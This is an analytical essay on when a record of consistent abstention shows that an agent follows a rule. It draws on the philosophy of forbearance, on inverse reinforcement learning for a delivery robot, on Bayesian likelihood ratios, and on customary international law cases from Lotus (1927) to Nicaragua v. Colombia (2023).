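# When an agent's consistent abstention is evidence of a rule it follows

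## What it means to abstain, and what else could explain it

People, companies and states leave many things undone, sometimes because of a rule. International lawyers need to know when a rule is the reason because, on one view, a state's abstention helps to make unwritten law only if it comes from a sense of duty. Engineers need to know because they want machines to learn what is forbidden by watching what people never do. Both start from a non-practice, the fact that nobody does a certain thing, whatever the reason. A prohibition, meaning a rule against doing it, is only one possible cause of a non-practice.

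### A lawn nobody crosses

Suppose a company wants a delivery robot to carry parcels around a housing estate. For a month the robot only records how the residents walk. Between the car park and one of the buildings lies a lawn. The straight line across it is shorter than the path around it, yet in the whole month nobody takes it. The company has to decide whether the robot may. At least six explanations fit the recording:

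- A rule: residents believe that one must not walk on the grass, because of a sign, a lease or local custom.
- Prudence: they fear cost or trouble, such as mud, a sprinkler or a fine. (A fine implies that somebody has made a rule, but a resident who keeps off only to save the money is not acting out of respect for it.)
- Indifference: they see nothing wrong with crossing, but the half-minute saved is hardly ever worth leaving the path for.
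- No opportunity: a fence stood around the lawn all month.
- Inability: the bank at its edge is too steep for them to climb.
- Ignorance: a hedge hides the gap where one could get through, and nobody knows about it.

What the robot should do depends on why the residents avoid the short cut. If they are following a rule, the robot should keep off the lawn even when a parcel is late. If they are avoiding mud, wide wheels may solve the problem. If they never had a use for the short cut, the robot can take it whenever it is useful. If the robot guesses wrong, it will either damage the lawn or take needless detours for years.

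Psychologists have studied what keeps people off real lawns. Hayes and Cone (1977), in *Decelerating Environmentally Destructive Lawn-Walking*, tested six methods in a park and observed 1,885 people. Signs and physical barriers worked best, so people may stay off a lawn because of a request or an obstacle. Smith and Bennett (1992), in *Several Antecedent Strategies in Reduction of an Environmentally Destructive Behavior*, compared kinds of sign. A specific request reduced lawn-walking, and it worked better when the sign also named the consequences of walking there. Naming the consequences without the request had no effect. This is some evidence that a request can keep people off the grass when a warning alone does not. It is only weak evidence against prudence as an explanation, because a walker can read about consequences for the grass without fearing any for himself.

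### Forbearing, refraining and abstaining

Philosophers of action have long distinguished not doing something from holding back from it. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright calls holding back "forbearance" and says that an agent forbears to do a thing on some occasion if he can do it and does not. By this definition, nobody can forbear to close a window that is already closed, or to change the weather.

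This is the weakest of several grades of forbearance, and it applies even to an agent who never notices his chance to act. In a stronger sense, an agent forbears only what he knows he can do. A still stronger sense also requires that he choose not to do it, and the strongest also requires that he feel an inclination to do it. Von Wright keeps the word "abstain" for this last case of resisted temptation. The sense that adds only knowledge is the most useful for interpreting a record of behaviour, so the working definition of abstention is not doing something one could have done, knowing that one could. A definition that required a choice or a temptation would assume part of the answer, since the agent's reason is what is in doubt.

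By that definition, residents are abstaining if they stay off the short cut because they obey a rule, dislike mud or have no use for it. The other three explanations do not describe abstention, because the residents are blocked by a fence, cannot climb the bank or do not know about the gap in the hedge.

Von Wright distinguishes two senses of "can". One is the ability to do a kind of act, which is know-how that a person keeps from one occasion to the next, and the other is success on a single occasion. A fence prevents success without removing the know-how. He also describes a man beside a river that is too wide for him to swim across, though the man isn't certain of that. The man cannot forbear to swim across, because he could not do it, but he can forbear to try. An onlooker would see him stay on the bank in both cases, so the difference between the two abilities isn't visible from outside.

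Perhaps an observer could look for the holding back itself. One widely endorsed formal analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* sets out, treats refraining as something an agent brings about: she brings it about that she does not bring about the thing in question. Randolph Clarke, in *Negative Agency* (2022), doubts that there is always anything to find. He grants that a mime who holds a pose is working at not moving, and that someone who distrusts her own self-control may push her hands into her pockets to keep them from a box of chocolates. But a person whose arms simply hang at her sides while she leaves the chocolates alone need not be performing any act of refraining. Clarke thinks that she refrains if five things are true of her:

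- she has the ability and the opportunity to take one;
- she believes that she can;
- she intends not to;
- that intention stops her without taking away her control over the matter;
- she is aware that she is not taking one.

He offers these conditions as sufficient and allows that people refrain in other ways too. Most of the conditions concern her state of mind. A camera beside the lawn might record the equivalent of hands in pockets, such as a resident stepping towards the grass and turning back, but it would not record the other conditions.

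Clarke gave up smoking twenty years ago, never feels tempted now, and still counts the whole period as refraining. A resident who stopped crossing lawns long ago on principle may be like him. On film she looks exactly like a neighbour who never cared, so a lack of visible temptation does not show that there is no rule. It is also possible to see a rule where there is none. Clarke describes a walker at a fork who takes the shorter left-hand path, knowing she will miss the scenery on the right. She intentionally does not take the right-hand path, though she has nothing against it.

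Philosophers disagree about how much awareness intentional abstention requires. Kärki (2024), in *Evaluating action possibilities*, argues that to omit an act intentionally, a person must have it in mind, if only as an image, and judge it as something not to be done. Clarke allows that someone can intentionally miss a conference without thinking about it on the day. Kärki's view places much habitual behaviour closer to ignorance than to obedience. On this view, residents who never think of the short cut are not intentionally keeping off the grass, even if, when asked, they would endorse a rule against crossing it.

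This report uses "abstention" rather than "omission" because "abstention" leaves open whether any norm is involved. Clarke's *What is an omission?* (2012) holds that not doing something generally counts as an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for doing it, whereas Kärki uses the word without that condition.

### What a machine can take from the record

Each recorded walk around the lawn is a demonstration, a piece of behaviour from which a machine learns. The simplest method is for the robot to copy which way people turn at each point, but this helps little where the robot's situation differs from the residents'. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries to work out what people are after. It assumes that they act to gain something, represents the gain from each outcome as a number, called the reward, and reasons backwards from their behaviour to the reward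 they seem to be pursuing. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates it with an expert who demonstrates routes through a city, and the learner has to work out what made those routes good.

Engineers want this partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention robots that clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious formula. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

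The lawn example shows a weakness of the method, which is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A very large penalty for stepping on grass would explain the recorded walks, but so would a moderate penalty or a small bonus for paving. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) states that infinitely many rewards can explain an expert's behaviour, no matter how many demonstrations there are. Constraint inference looks for the acts that a demonstrator treats as forbidden or impossible, and one paper on it, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), notes that even a reward of zero everywhere explains the behaviour. Under that reward every route is equally good, including the one around the lawn.

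The last explanation, a reward of zero, is easy to rule out. Many current methods predict how often people will take each route, not only whether a route is acceptable. With a reward of zero, such a method would predict that people sometimes wander over the grass, so a month without a footprint is evidence against it. The large penalty and the moderate one are harder to tell apart, because people would hardly ever cross under either. The difference may show only when conditions change, such as when the path on the estate is closed for repairs. Rawat and Rust likewise point out that rewards that fit the data equally well can imply different behaviour in a new environment.

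Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *CREStE*, when they trained a real pavement robot to navigate parks, shopping areas and residential streets. They found expert demonstrations too weak a guide to which features of a scene matter most. From demonstrations alone, for instance, it is difficult to learn that a robot must not run into walls but may brush through tall grass. They therefore asked people what the robot should avoid instead of relying on what the experts had happened to avoid. Their system first learns from demonstrations, then generates alternative routes where its plans depart from the expert's, asks a person to mark the unwanted ones, and learns again. The robot needed 70 percent fewer human interventions per mission than the best existing systems, but some of that gain came from better perception, so the figure does not measure what the marked routes contributed.

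### What twenty abstentions are worth

Probability theory gives an exact answer to how far a record should move an observer. The prior odds say how likely the rule is, compared with some rival explanation, before anyone has watched the lawn. The likelihood ratio of an observation says how much more probable that observation is under the rule than under the rival. The odds after twenty observations are then

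posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₂₀

If a rule-follower always stays off, every abstention has probability 1 under the rule. If a resident of the rival kind stays off with probability *q*, each abstention contributes a factor of 1/*q*, and twenty contribute 1/*q*²⁰. The rates in this table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Rival explanation | Chance of staying off on one occasion | Likelihood ratio after 20 occasions | After 200 occasions |
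|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, with no rule | 70% | about 1,250 | about 10³¹ |
| Indifference | 98% | about 1.5 | about 57 |
| Prudence | 99% | about 1.2 | about 7.5 |
| No opportunity | 100% | exactly 1 | exactly 1 |

An observer who began with even odds between the rule and temptation would end up more than 99.9 percent sure of the rule. If he began with even odds between the rule and indifference, the same twenty abstentions would make him only 60 percent sure. The strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the empty lawn would be if there were no rule. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, derive the same result for absences in general. Someone who has not yet seen an event can conclude that it never happens or that it is possible but has not happened so far, and the choice should depend on how likely the absence would be if the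 event were possible.

The rule looks weaker when it is compared with all the rival explanations at once. If the rule and the four explanations in the table each start with a probability of 20 percent, then after twenty abstentions the rule and lack of opportunity have both risen to about 29 percent. Prudence is at 23 percent, indifference is at 19 percent, and only temptation is close to zero.

These figures assume that rule-followers never slip, and multiplying the ratios assumes that each occasion is independent of the others. Both assumptions favour the rule. Real rule-followers do slip, and if they stay off 99 percent of the time, like the prudent residents in the table, the ratio between the two is 1 however long the record. Occasions are also not independent when residents keep to the path because they see their neighbours do so, or when the camera films one resident twenty times.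 Such records provide less evidence than the number of occasions suggests.

A longer record helps where two explanations predict slightly different rates. About 350 abstentions would count as heavily against indifference as twenty do against temptation, and about 710 would count as heavily against prudence. No number of abstentions can favour the rule over an explanation that predicts the same abstention, such as the fence or a fear of fines so strong that nobody ever takes the risk. In the five-way comparison, more footage of the same kind would move the probabilities of the rule and the fence towards 50 percent each.

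## The view that abstention counts only when it comes from a sense of duty

International lawyers have traditionally held that a record of abstention, however long, helps to prove a prohibition only if the states abstained because they believed the law required it. Counting more abstentions cannot show why the states abstained, so these lawyers also ask for evidence of that belief.

### Practice and conviction

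Customary international law is the unwritten law between states. No legislature enacts it, so a court must work out which regularities in states' conduct are law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, describes custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law", which lawyers read as two requirements. States must generally act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it. This belief is called *opinio juris*. Because states have no minds, lawyers look for it in what governments, legislatures and courts put on record.

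The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that works on codifying international law, studied how to identify custom from 2012 to 2018. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) contains the Commission's sixteen conclusions. Conclusion 2 requires both practice and conviction, and conclusion 3 requires an investigator to establish each separately. The commentary in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describes practice without conviction as a non-binding usage, and conviction without practice as mere aspiration. One of its examples of usage is the red carpet that governments roll out for a visiting head of state without any sense of legal obligation.

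### A collision at sea

The classic statement about abstention comes from *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, sinking the collier and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, its officer of the watch, and the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France maintained that only French courts could try him, and the two governments agreed to let the Permanent Court decide.

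In one of its arguments, France pointed out that collisions often led to civil suits but rarely came before criminal courts. The French agent inferred that only the state whose flag a ship flew ever prosecuted its officers, and that all other states, by abstaining, had tacitly consented to a rule.

The judges doubted whether a shortage of reported cases proved that only flag states prosecuted (p. 28 of the judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts). Even if it did, they wrote, it would prove only that states had "often, in practice, abstained" from prosecuting, not that they felt obliged to abstain. One could speak of a custom only if states abstained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain".

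The Court also had evidence that pointed the other way. Italian and Belgian courts had each heard a criminal case about a collision with a foreign ship, and apparently neither France, in the Italian case, nor Germany, in the Belgian one, protested. The judges thought it unlikely that the two governments would have kept quiet if they had believed the proceedings broke international law. So the Court drew a conclusion from states' failure to protest, even though it refused to draw one from their failure to prosecute, which is also an abstention.

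This is less inconsistent than it looks. A prosecutor may leave a collision alone for many reasons, and prosecutions would probably be rare with or without a rule. But a government has an obvious reason to complain when a foreign court tries a case that the government considers its own, so its silence would be surprising if it believed in the rule. Judge Loder, who dissented, warned that the absence of disputes over a foreign law proves little, because a dispute arises only when somebody applies the law. His warning is fair, but it does not apply to these two cases, because the courts had gone ahead with them. The judges divided equally, and Turkey won on the president's casting vote. Loder mainly objected to the judgment's idea that states may do whatever no rule forbids.

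### From asylum to arrest warrants

The International Court of Justice took the same line in 1950. *Asylum (Colombia/Peru)* (1950), the Court's press notice from the day of the judgment, reports that the Colombian ambassador in Lima had granted asylum to Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of a Peruvian political party, after a military rebellion. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom let it decide by itself, with binding effect on Peru, whether his alleged offence was political. The Court found the practice too contradictory to support any such custom. It added that when governments had respected asylum in earlier cases by not insisting on the fugitive's return, they seemed to have acted out of convenience or political expediency, without "any feeling of legal obligation". Colombia would probably have lost on the inconsistency alone, so the case does not test how the Court would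 treat a uniform record with no sense of legal duty behind it.

In 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom required them and Germany to divide the North Sea bed along a line at equal distances from their coasts. Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* reports that the Court rejected this argument by eleven votes to six. Some states had drawn their boundaries this way, but the Court held that even many more examples would not have been enough, because states must also "feel that they are conforming to what amounts to a legal obligation". The judges noted that governments almost invariably follow many practices of ceremony and protocol, but do so out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. The case concerned acts rather than abstentions, which were the issue in *Lotus*. But if drawing a boundary does not reveal a sense of duty, abstaining can hardly reveal one,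 because a government must at least decide on a boundary, whereas it may abstain without deciding anything.

The fullest judicial discussion of the rival explanations is in a dissent. In April 2000 Belgium issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 2002 the Court found by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated his immunity (the human rights website Derechos reproduces the judgment as *Décision judiciaire*). *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Van den Wyngaert* (2002) objected that nobody had shown a settled practice of granting immunity to foreign ministers. The Court had heard of only one case in which a foreign minister was granted immunity, from Hawaii in 1963. Judge Van den Wyngaert saw at most a "negative practice" of not prosecuting foreign ministers,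 and states might have had reasons for this other than a sense of duty. She listed courtesy, political considerations, practical concerns and the lack of any jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad.

Belgium's own conduct shows how hard it is to interpret such restraint. Van den Wyngaert recounts that Belgium did not enforce the warrant when Yerodia came on an official visit in June 2000, and did not ask for his extradition while he was in office. An observer could attribute this to respect for a legal immunity or to politeness toward a guest.

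She required abstention to rest on a "conscious decision", whereas the *Lotus* court required consciousness of a duty. A government can consciously decide to spare a visiting minister out of courtesy. Since she quoted *Lotus* in support, she probably meant consciousness of a duty. The majority found that a rule existed, so her dissent does not state the law on ministers' immunity. But by her account they reasoned from the functions of a foreign minister and by analogy with diplomats and heads of state. They did not rely on abstentions, so they did not answer her point about what abstention can prove.

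### What the Commission requires

The Commission turned these cases into a set of tests. Each of them guards against some of the innocent explanations for the empty lawn.

| Conclusion | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The state must be conscious of refraining, and nobody may simply assume that it is | Ignorance |
| 8 | The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and the states taking part should include those with an opportunity to apply the rule | No opportunity, inability |
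| 9 | States must act from a sense of legal right or obligation, and usage or habit is not enough | Prudence, indifference, courtesy |
| 10 | Silence about the conduct of others counts only if a state knew of it, could react and had cause to | Silence that has nothing to do with the law |

Conclusion 6 provides only that practice may include inaction "under certain circumstances". The commentary adds that the inaction must be deliberate. The Commission's examples include abstaining from the use of force and abstaining from criminal proceedings against foreign officials, the restraint at issue in Van den Wyngaert's dissent. It lists these as forms of practice, so they must still pass the test of conclusion 9 before they prove a rule.

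According to the commentary, the states taking part should "include" those that had an opportunity to apply the rule, which does not exclude other states. But the Commission adds that an investigator must look at the states most concerned with a subject. For a rule about navigation, these would be the relevant coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. If a landlocked country without a merchant fleet never obstructs foreign shipping, that is almost no evidence about the law of the sea.

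Under conclusion 9, practice fails the test if states are moved "solely" by courtesy, expediency or convenience, so a state may have mixed motives as long as a sense of law is among them. Conclusion 9 also limits which duties count. A state that abstains only because it has signed a treaty is obeying a rule, but its abstention does not by itself show that custom forbids the act to states outside the treaty. Similarly, if a resident keeps off the lawn because of a clause in his own lease, his abstention is not evidence of a rule for the whole estate.

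### The debate about silence

Conclusion 10 deals with a different kind of inaction, in which one state does something and the others don't object. Michael Wood (2015), then the Commission's rapporteur on the subject, separates the two kinds in *Third report on identification of customary international law*. Not prosecuting foreign ministers is a practice, which may or may not come with a conviction. If a state doesn't protest when another state prosecutes them, its silence may be evidence of a conviction that the prosecution is lawful. Wood borrows the terms "ambiguous omission", for an abstention that nobody can clearly show was accepted as law, and "qualified silence", for silence that amounts to agreement.

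His footnotes record much disagreement about how easily silence qualifies. The Dutch lawyer Meijers held that a lack of protest is enough to create a rule, and that inactive states are carried along by active ones. Orakhelashvili replied, in effect, that tolerating a practice is not accepting it as law. Shaw thought failures to act reveal a state's attitudes as much as actions do, though he allowed that a state may fail to act because it is unable or unwilling. Within the Commission, Kittichaisaree pointed out that a government may have many plausible reasons for not protesting a breach besides thinking it lawful. Bos argued that states cannot, in practice, live under a permanent obligation to protest everything they dislike.

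Wood answered by setting three conditions. The conduct must call for a response, usually because it affects the interests of the silent state. That state must have known of the conduct, or the circumstances must justify assuming that it did. Its silence must also have lasted long enough. He cites the *Fisheries* case of 1951, in which the Court noted that the United Kingdom had not contested Norway's practice for more than sixty years. The conclusion Wood proposed in 2015 mentioned only the first condition. The Commission's final text of 2018 also requires that the failure to react continue "over time" and that states have been "in a position to react".

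### Why insist on the reason

The first argument for the view is that if regular abstention alone made law, states would be bound by their courtesies. A government that chose not to prosecute a visiting minister, purely out of politeness, could help create a duty never to prosecute one. Governments that foresaw this might become less willing to show restraint, or might prosecute now and then to preserve their freedom to do so.

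The principle that states are bound only by consent also supports this view. The judges in *Lotus* held that the rules binding on states come from the states' free will, as shown in treaties or in usages that they generally accept as expressing principles of law. A state that stays out of a quarrel because it is expensive has not thereby consented to a rule requiring it to stay out.

The argument about evidence carries over best to other agents. As with the lawn, abstention alone is hardly better evidence of a rule than of courtesy or caution. Wood warns against "double counting", which means using the same conduct as both the practice and the proof of the conviction. An investigator who did this would find a conviction behind every regularity, so the second requirement would exclude nothing. The Commission does allow the same document to be evidence of both, provided that the investigator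 examines it separately for each. When a national court dismisses a case because it judges that international law forbids the prosecution, the dismissal is an abstention and the reasoning shows why the court abstained.

In law, however, the conviction is one of the two elements of a customary rule, so if people uniformly abstain without it, there is no customary rule. The case of the company with the delivery robot is different because a clause in the lease may forbid walking on the grass whatever the residents believe. For the company, the residents' reasons for staying off the grass are only evidence that the lease has such a clause.

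### States that never explain themselves

A common complaint is that the test requires evidence that seldom exists. Governments explain their actions far more often than their inaction. The problem is worst for the rules that states follow most consistently, because when nobody breaks a prohibition, nobody has occasion to protest, prosecute or deliver a judgment. The United Nations commentary partly concedes this, noting that there may be little practice to find apart from inaction when a rule is prohibitive, and that such cases are likely to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. That acceptance is the element for which silent states provide the least evidence.

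Defenders can reply that an agent need not give a reason each time it abstains. The Commission's list of acceptable evidence includes statements in international debates, pleadings before courts, military manuals, diplomatic correspondence and the published opinions of government lawyers. A single public statement that an act is unlawful can explain decades of abstention. An investigator may even start with a text that expresses a legal conviction and then check whether the practice matches it.

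This works well for subjects that governments discuss often, such as the use of force. It helps much less with obscure subjects. In 1926, for example, few foreign ministries probably had a published position on criminal trials after collisions at sea. Governments' statements may also be insincere, since a state that holds back out of fear has good reason to present its caution as respect for the law.

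If nobody can establish a practice accepted as law, the Commission concludes that the alleged rule does not exist. Anyone who applies this view will therefore sometimes miss a rule that states feel bound by but have never mentioned. The main dispute is whether that drawback is too serious, and the Court has not always accepted it. In *Nicaragua v. Colombia* (2023), it was ready to infer a sense of legal duty from widespread abstention.

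### The first abstainers

The other well-known objection is a paradox. Suppose a custom against some act arose because states abstained in the belief that the law forbade it. The first states to abstain did so before the rule existed. If they believed the law already forbade the act, they were mistaken, and if they did not, their abstention lacked the required belief and should not have counted. It then seems that a custom can begin only if states are mistaken about the law.

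Wood replies that the conviction may start as something weaker. States may come to think that an act ought to be unlawful, behave accordingly, and later regard the prohibition as law. He admits that this early opinion is not *opinio juris* in the strict sense, but says it can be "backdated" once a matching practice has developed. According to a French textbook he cites, repetition usually produces a sense of obligation, but sometimes a felt need for a rule comes first and the practice follows. South Africa's representative at the United Nations argued that both elements must be present in the end, whichever came first.

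The reply removes the contradiction but raises another problem. A state that abstains because it thinks an act should be illegal is acting on a moral or political opinion, and under conclusion 9 investigators must distinguish such motives from a sense of law. Defenders therefore have to say that the test applies when a court looks for the rule, and not to every earlier abstention. That position is reasonable, and it fits the Commission's decision to address how custom is identified and not, directly, how it develops. It also means that a long record of abstention may contain an early period when nobody was following a rule. An observer who takes the whole record as obedience will date the rule too early and overestimate the evidence for it.

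Investigators face a related charge of circularity. Fortuna, Gorobets and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Approaches to CIL and Its Interpretation*, argue that nobody can collect state practice as raw fact, because one needs a possible rule in mind to know which facts to collect. They accept that this is circular but deny that it is viciously so, since the investigator still has to weigh the facts after selecting them. On their account, rules can develop from patterns of behaviour, even though nobody can infer them from the facts alone. Abstention is an extreme case, because at any moment there are countless things a state is not doing, and only a suspected prohibition makes one of them worth recording.

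## The view that widespread and costly abstention can prove a rule by itself

Other lawyers think that a court can sometimes infer the sense of duty from the abstentions alone, without separate proof of belief. Governments seldom give up something valuable for no reason. If many of them do so for years, and each loses by it, a sense of duty explains their abstention better than courtesy, habit or indifference. American judges reason in much the same way about attractive powers that a government has never used.

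The view is most useful for prohibitions that states hardly ever break or discuss. It also fits the calculation in the lawn example, since costly abstention would usually be unlikely without a rule.

In his 1987 article *Custom on a Sliding Scale*, the American international lawyer Frederic Kirgis argued that practice and conviction (*opinio juris*) can make up for each other. If practice is very frequent and consistent, a court needs little or no separate evidence of conviction, unless something shows that the states acted for non-legal reasons. The patchier the practice, the more evidence of conviction the court needs. How far one can replace the other also depends on the activity and on how reasonable the alleged rule is.

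The International Court of Justice had already come close to this position. In 1984 the chamber that drew a sea boundary between Canada and the United States in the Gulf of Maine wrote that one can find *opinio juris* by induction from "a sufficiently extensive and convincing practice". The full Court relied on those words in July 2023, when it derived a prohibition largely from what states had not claimed.

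### Fifty miles of seabed

The case is the International Court of Justice's *Question of the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf between Nicaragua and Colombia* (2023) (*Nicaragua v. Colombia*). It concerns the continental shelf, the area of seabed whose oil, gas and minerals only the coastal state may exploit. Every coastal state has a shelf of up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres), whatever the seabed is like. It may claim more, often up to 350 nautical miles, if its land mass continues under the sea beyond that distance.

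Suppose two states face each other across 500 nautical miles of water, and the land mass of one continues under the sea for 350. Its shelf would reach to within 150 miles of the other's coast, so the last 50 miles would lie inside the 200-mile zone that the neighbour has by distance alone. If the first state ends its claim at the edge of that zone, it gives up a strip of seabed 50 miles wide and whatever lies beneath it.

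Nicaragua asked the Court to award it seabed of this kind off Colombia's coast. Colombia replied that customary law forbids such claims. Customary law mattered because Colombia has not joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that sets out these zones.

Colombia's evidence came from a procedure under that treaty. A state that wants seabed beyond 200 miles submits its data to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (here, the shelf commission). Limits that the state then sets on the basis of the commission's recommendations are final and binding. Colombia counted 93 submissions. It said that in 55 of them the geology would have allowed a claim inside a neighbour's 200-mile zone, and that 51 of those 55 included no such claim. Colombia's last written pleading attributed the 51 submissions to 31 states, while *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson*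 gives the number of states as 39, out of 43 that could have made such a claim.

Colombia argued that nobody could believe that 31 states had a right to this seabed and "simply relinquished such title in return for nothing". One of its lawyers was Michael Wood, who as the International Law Commission's rapporteur had warned against double counting. *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa* reports Wood's argument that practice can indicate a legal conviction, especially when the conduct goes against the state's own interests. Nicaragua accepted the principle but denied that these states had acted out of a sense of legal obligation. It said they mainly wanted to keep their submissions out of disputes.

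### Paragraph 77

The Court rejected Nicaragua's two main requests by thirteen votes to four. It discussed state practice in one paragraph, the 77th. It observed that the "vast majority" of states making submissions had chosen not to claim seabed within 200 miles of another state's coast, and that the affected neighbours had objected to the few such claims that were made. The Court knew of no such claim by a coastal state outside the treaty. It therefore found the practice widespread and uniform enough for a customary rule. It added that the practice was so extensive and had lasted so long that it could also be seen as an expression of *opinio juris*.

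The Court conceded that legal duty may not have been the states' only motive. The International Law Commission's tests allow mixed motives as long as they include a sense of legal duty, but the Court did not explain how it knew that the states had acted from any such sense.

The Court also argued from the treaty. It thought the negotiators had assumed that a long shelf would extend only into seabed otherwise beyond every state's jurisdiction. Not all the judges in the majority relied on this. *Separate opinion of Judge Nolte* doubted that the treaty originally implied the prohibition and concluded that it had emerged later as custom, so Judge Nolte considered paragraph 77 particularly important. He denied that it rested on "a mere assertion", although he did not supply the missing analysis himself.

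These abstentions are better evidence than the ones in *Lotus*. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Charlesworth* (2023) points out that many states expressly drew their limits at a neighbour's 200-mile line, in a field that customary law plainly regulates. These states therefore knew what they were not claiming. Colombia had also counted only submissions in which the geology would have allowed a claim past that line. Ignorance, inability and lack of opportunity are therefore unlikely explanations, and the main remaining alternative to a rule is prudence.

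### Whether the abstention was costly

Iwasawa gives the fullest defence of the inference. He writes that states do not usually hold back from doing what they believe they have a right to do. If international law regulates a matter and states abstain against their own interests, he argues, a court may presume that they feel legally obliged to abstain. The other side can rebut this presumption, but in his view Nicaragua had offered only speculation.

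The presumption depends on abstention really being against a state's interests, and the value of the seabed alone does not settle that. A government also has to consider its chance of ever getting the strip and the cost of asking for it. If it feels no legal duty, it will claim the strip only when

chance of success × value of the strip > cost of claiming it

The dissenting judges gave reasons to doubt each part of this calculation. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Tomka* notes that some areas may not be valuable enough to claim. This can explain only some of the abstentions, since some states ran their claims right up to a neighbour's line, which they would have had little reason to do if they had no interest in the seabed.

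Charlesworth doubts that such a claim would succeed. When two states both have rights to the same seabed, a court divides it equitably, and she expects the neighbour would normally keep its full 200 miles. A government that foresees this will think it futile to pursue a long and costly procedure for an area it will never control, and it loses little by giving up the claim.

The most serious difficulty is that claiming has drawbacks of its own. The shelf commission's rules bar it from considering a submission from a state involved in a land or maritime dispute, and a neighbour's objection can be enough to show that there is one. A state that claims 50 contested miles may therefore delay a decision on a much larger area that nobody contests. Tomka points out that Nicaragua's submission had been stuck for ten years. Robinson found no recommendations for any of the four states (China, Somalia,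 Nicaragua and South Korea) that had claimed seabed in a neighbour's zone. Tomka also mentions that some governments may have wanted to avoid a diplomatic row.

The abstaining states also may not have given up their title. According to Tomka, Australia appears to think that a state may not need to make a submission for seabed within 200 miles of another state. If that is right, a government can leave that area out of its submission, get its recommendations, and still claim the area in negotiations or in court.

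### Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago's papers show the procedural motive. In an arbitration with Barbados that ended in 2006, the country argued that one state's shelf could overlap with another's 200-mile zone, and it maintained that view of the law in its 2009 submission to the shelf commission. But, as Tomka recounts, Barbados would not agree to refrain from objecting, so Trinidad and Tobago made sure the submission did not depend on any seabed within 200 miles of Barbados.

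On a map, Trinidad and Tobago's claim looks the same as one from a government that believed in the prohibition. Only the accompanying explanation shows that it believed the opposite. The case shows that a state can stop at the line without believing the law requires it to, but not how many other states did so for the same reason.

Tomka allows that some states may have felt legally bound, but he asks whether it is reasonable to suppose that all of them did. He writes that the Court "holds no crystal ball into the motives of States", and the public summaries of the submissions contain maps, coordinates and references to the treaty, but hardly ever a motive.

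Robinson goes further, arguing that the mere possibility of a non-legal motive "permeates and infects that practice in its entirety". Taken literally, this would exclude too much, because almost any lawful act could have some other motive, and a government may both fear an objection and think the claim unlawful. His point that the same incentive applied to each of the 39 states is more persuasive. He also notes that when the Court quoted the *Gulf of Maine* judgment, it left out the end of the sentence, "and not by deduction from preconceived ideas". That sentence requires practice to be convincing as well as extensive, and Robinson does not find practice convincing when the states may have had another reason for it.

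### Many states, one procedure

The number of abstaining states adds much evidence only if they decided for separate reasons. If the same fear was enough to stop all of them, the 39th abstention adds almost nothing to the first. The lawn calculation assumed independent occasions, and a small change to it shows how much a shared motive matters.

Suppose that there is no legal rule. Let *s* be the chance that the procedure by itself was enough to make every state stop short. If it was not enough, let each state stop short with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* states all stop short is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. If states that believe in the rule always obey it, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is

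LR = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ)

As the number of states grows, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the ratio approaches 1/*s* but can never exceed it. The table uses an invented value of 70 percent for *q* and ignores the states that did claim seabed in a neighbour's zone.

| Chance that the procedure alone would stop every state | Likelihood ratio from 10 states | From 39 states | Upper limit for any number of states |
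|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 35 | about 1.1 million | none |
| 1% | about 26 | about 100 | 100 |
| 10% | about 8 | about 10 | 10 |
| 50% | about 1.9 | about 2 | 2 |

An observer who is certain that the states had no common motive would find the record overwhelming evidence of the rule. But if the observer thinks there is an even chance that the procedure explains the whole record, the record should at most double the odds on the rule. A much lower chance is hard to justify, given that the commission's rule was public, the states that ignored it got no recommendations, and one government said openly that it had adjusted its claim because a neighbour might object.

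Counting submissions instead of states makes the record look even stronger, because some governments made more than one. The length of the practice, which the Court emphasised, adds little evidence of a rule if the same procedure was in force throughout. The exactness of the limits doesn't add any either, because a government that feared its neighbour's objection to anything beyond the line would stop at the same place as one that felt a duty.

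### Evidence from outside the procedure

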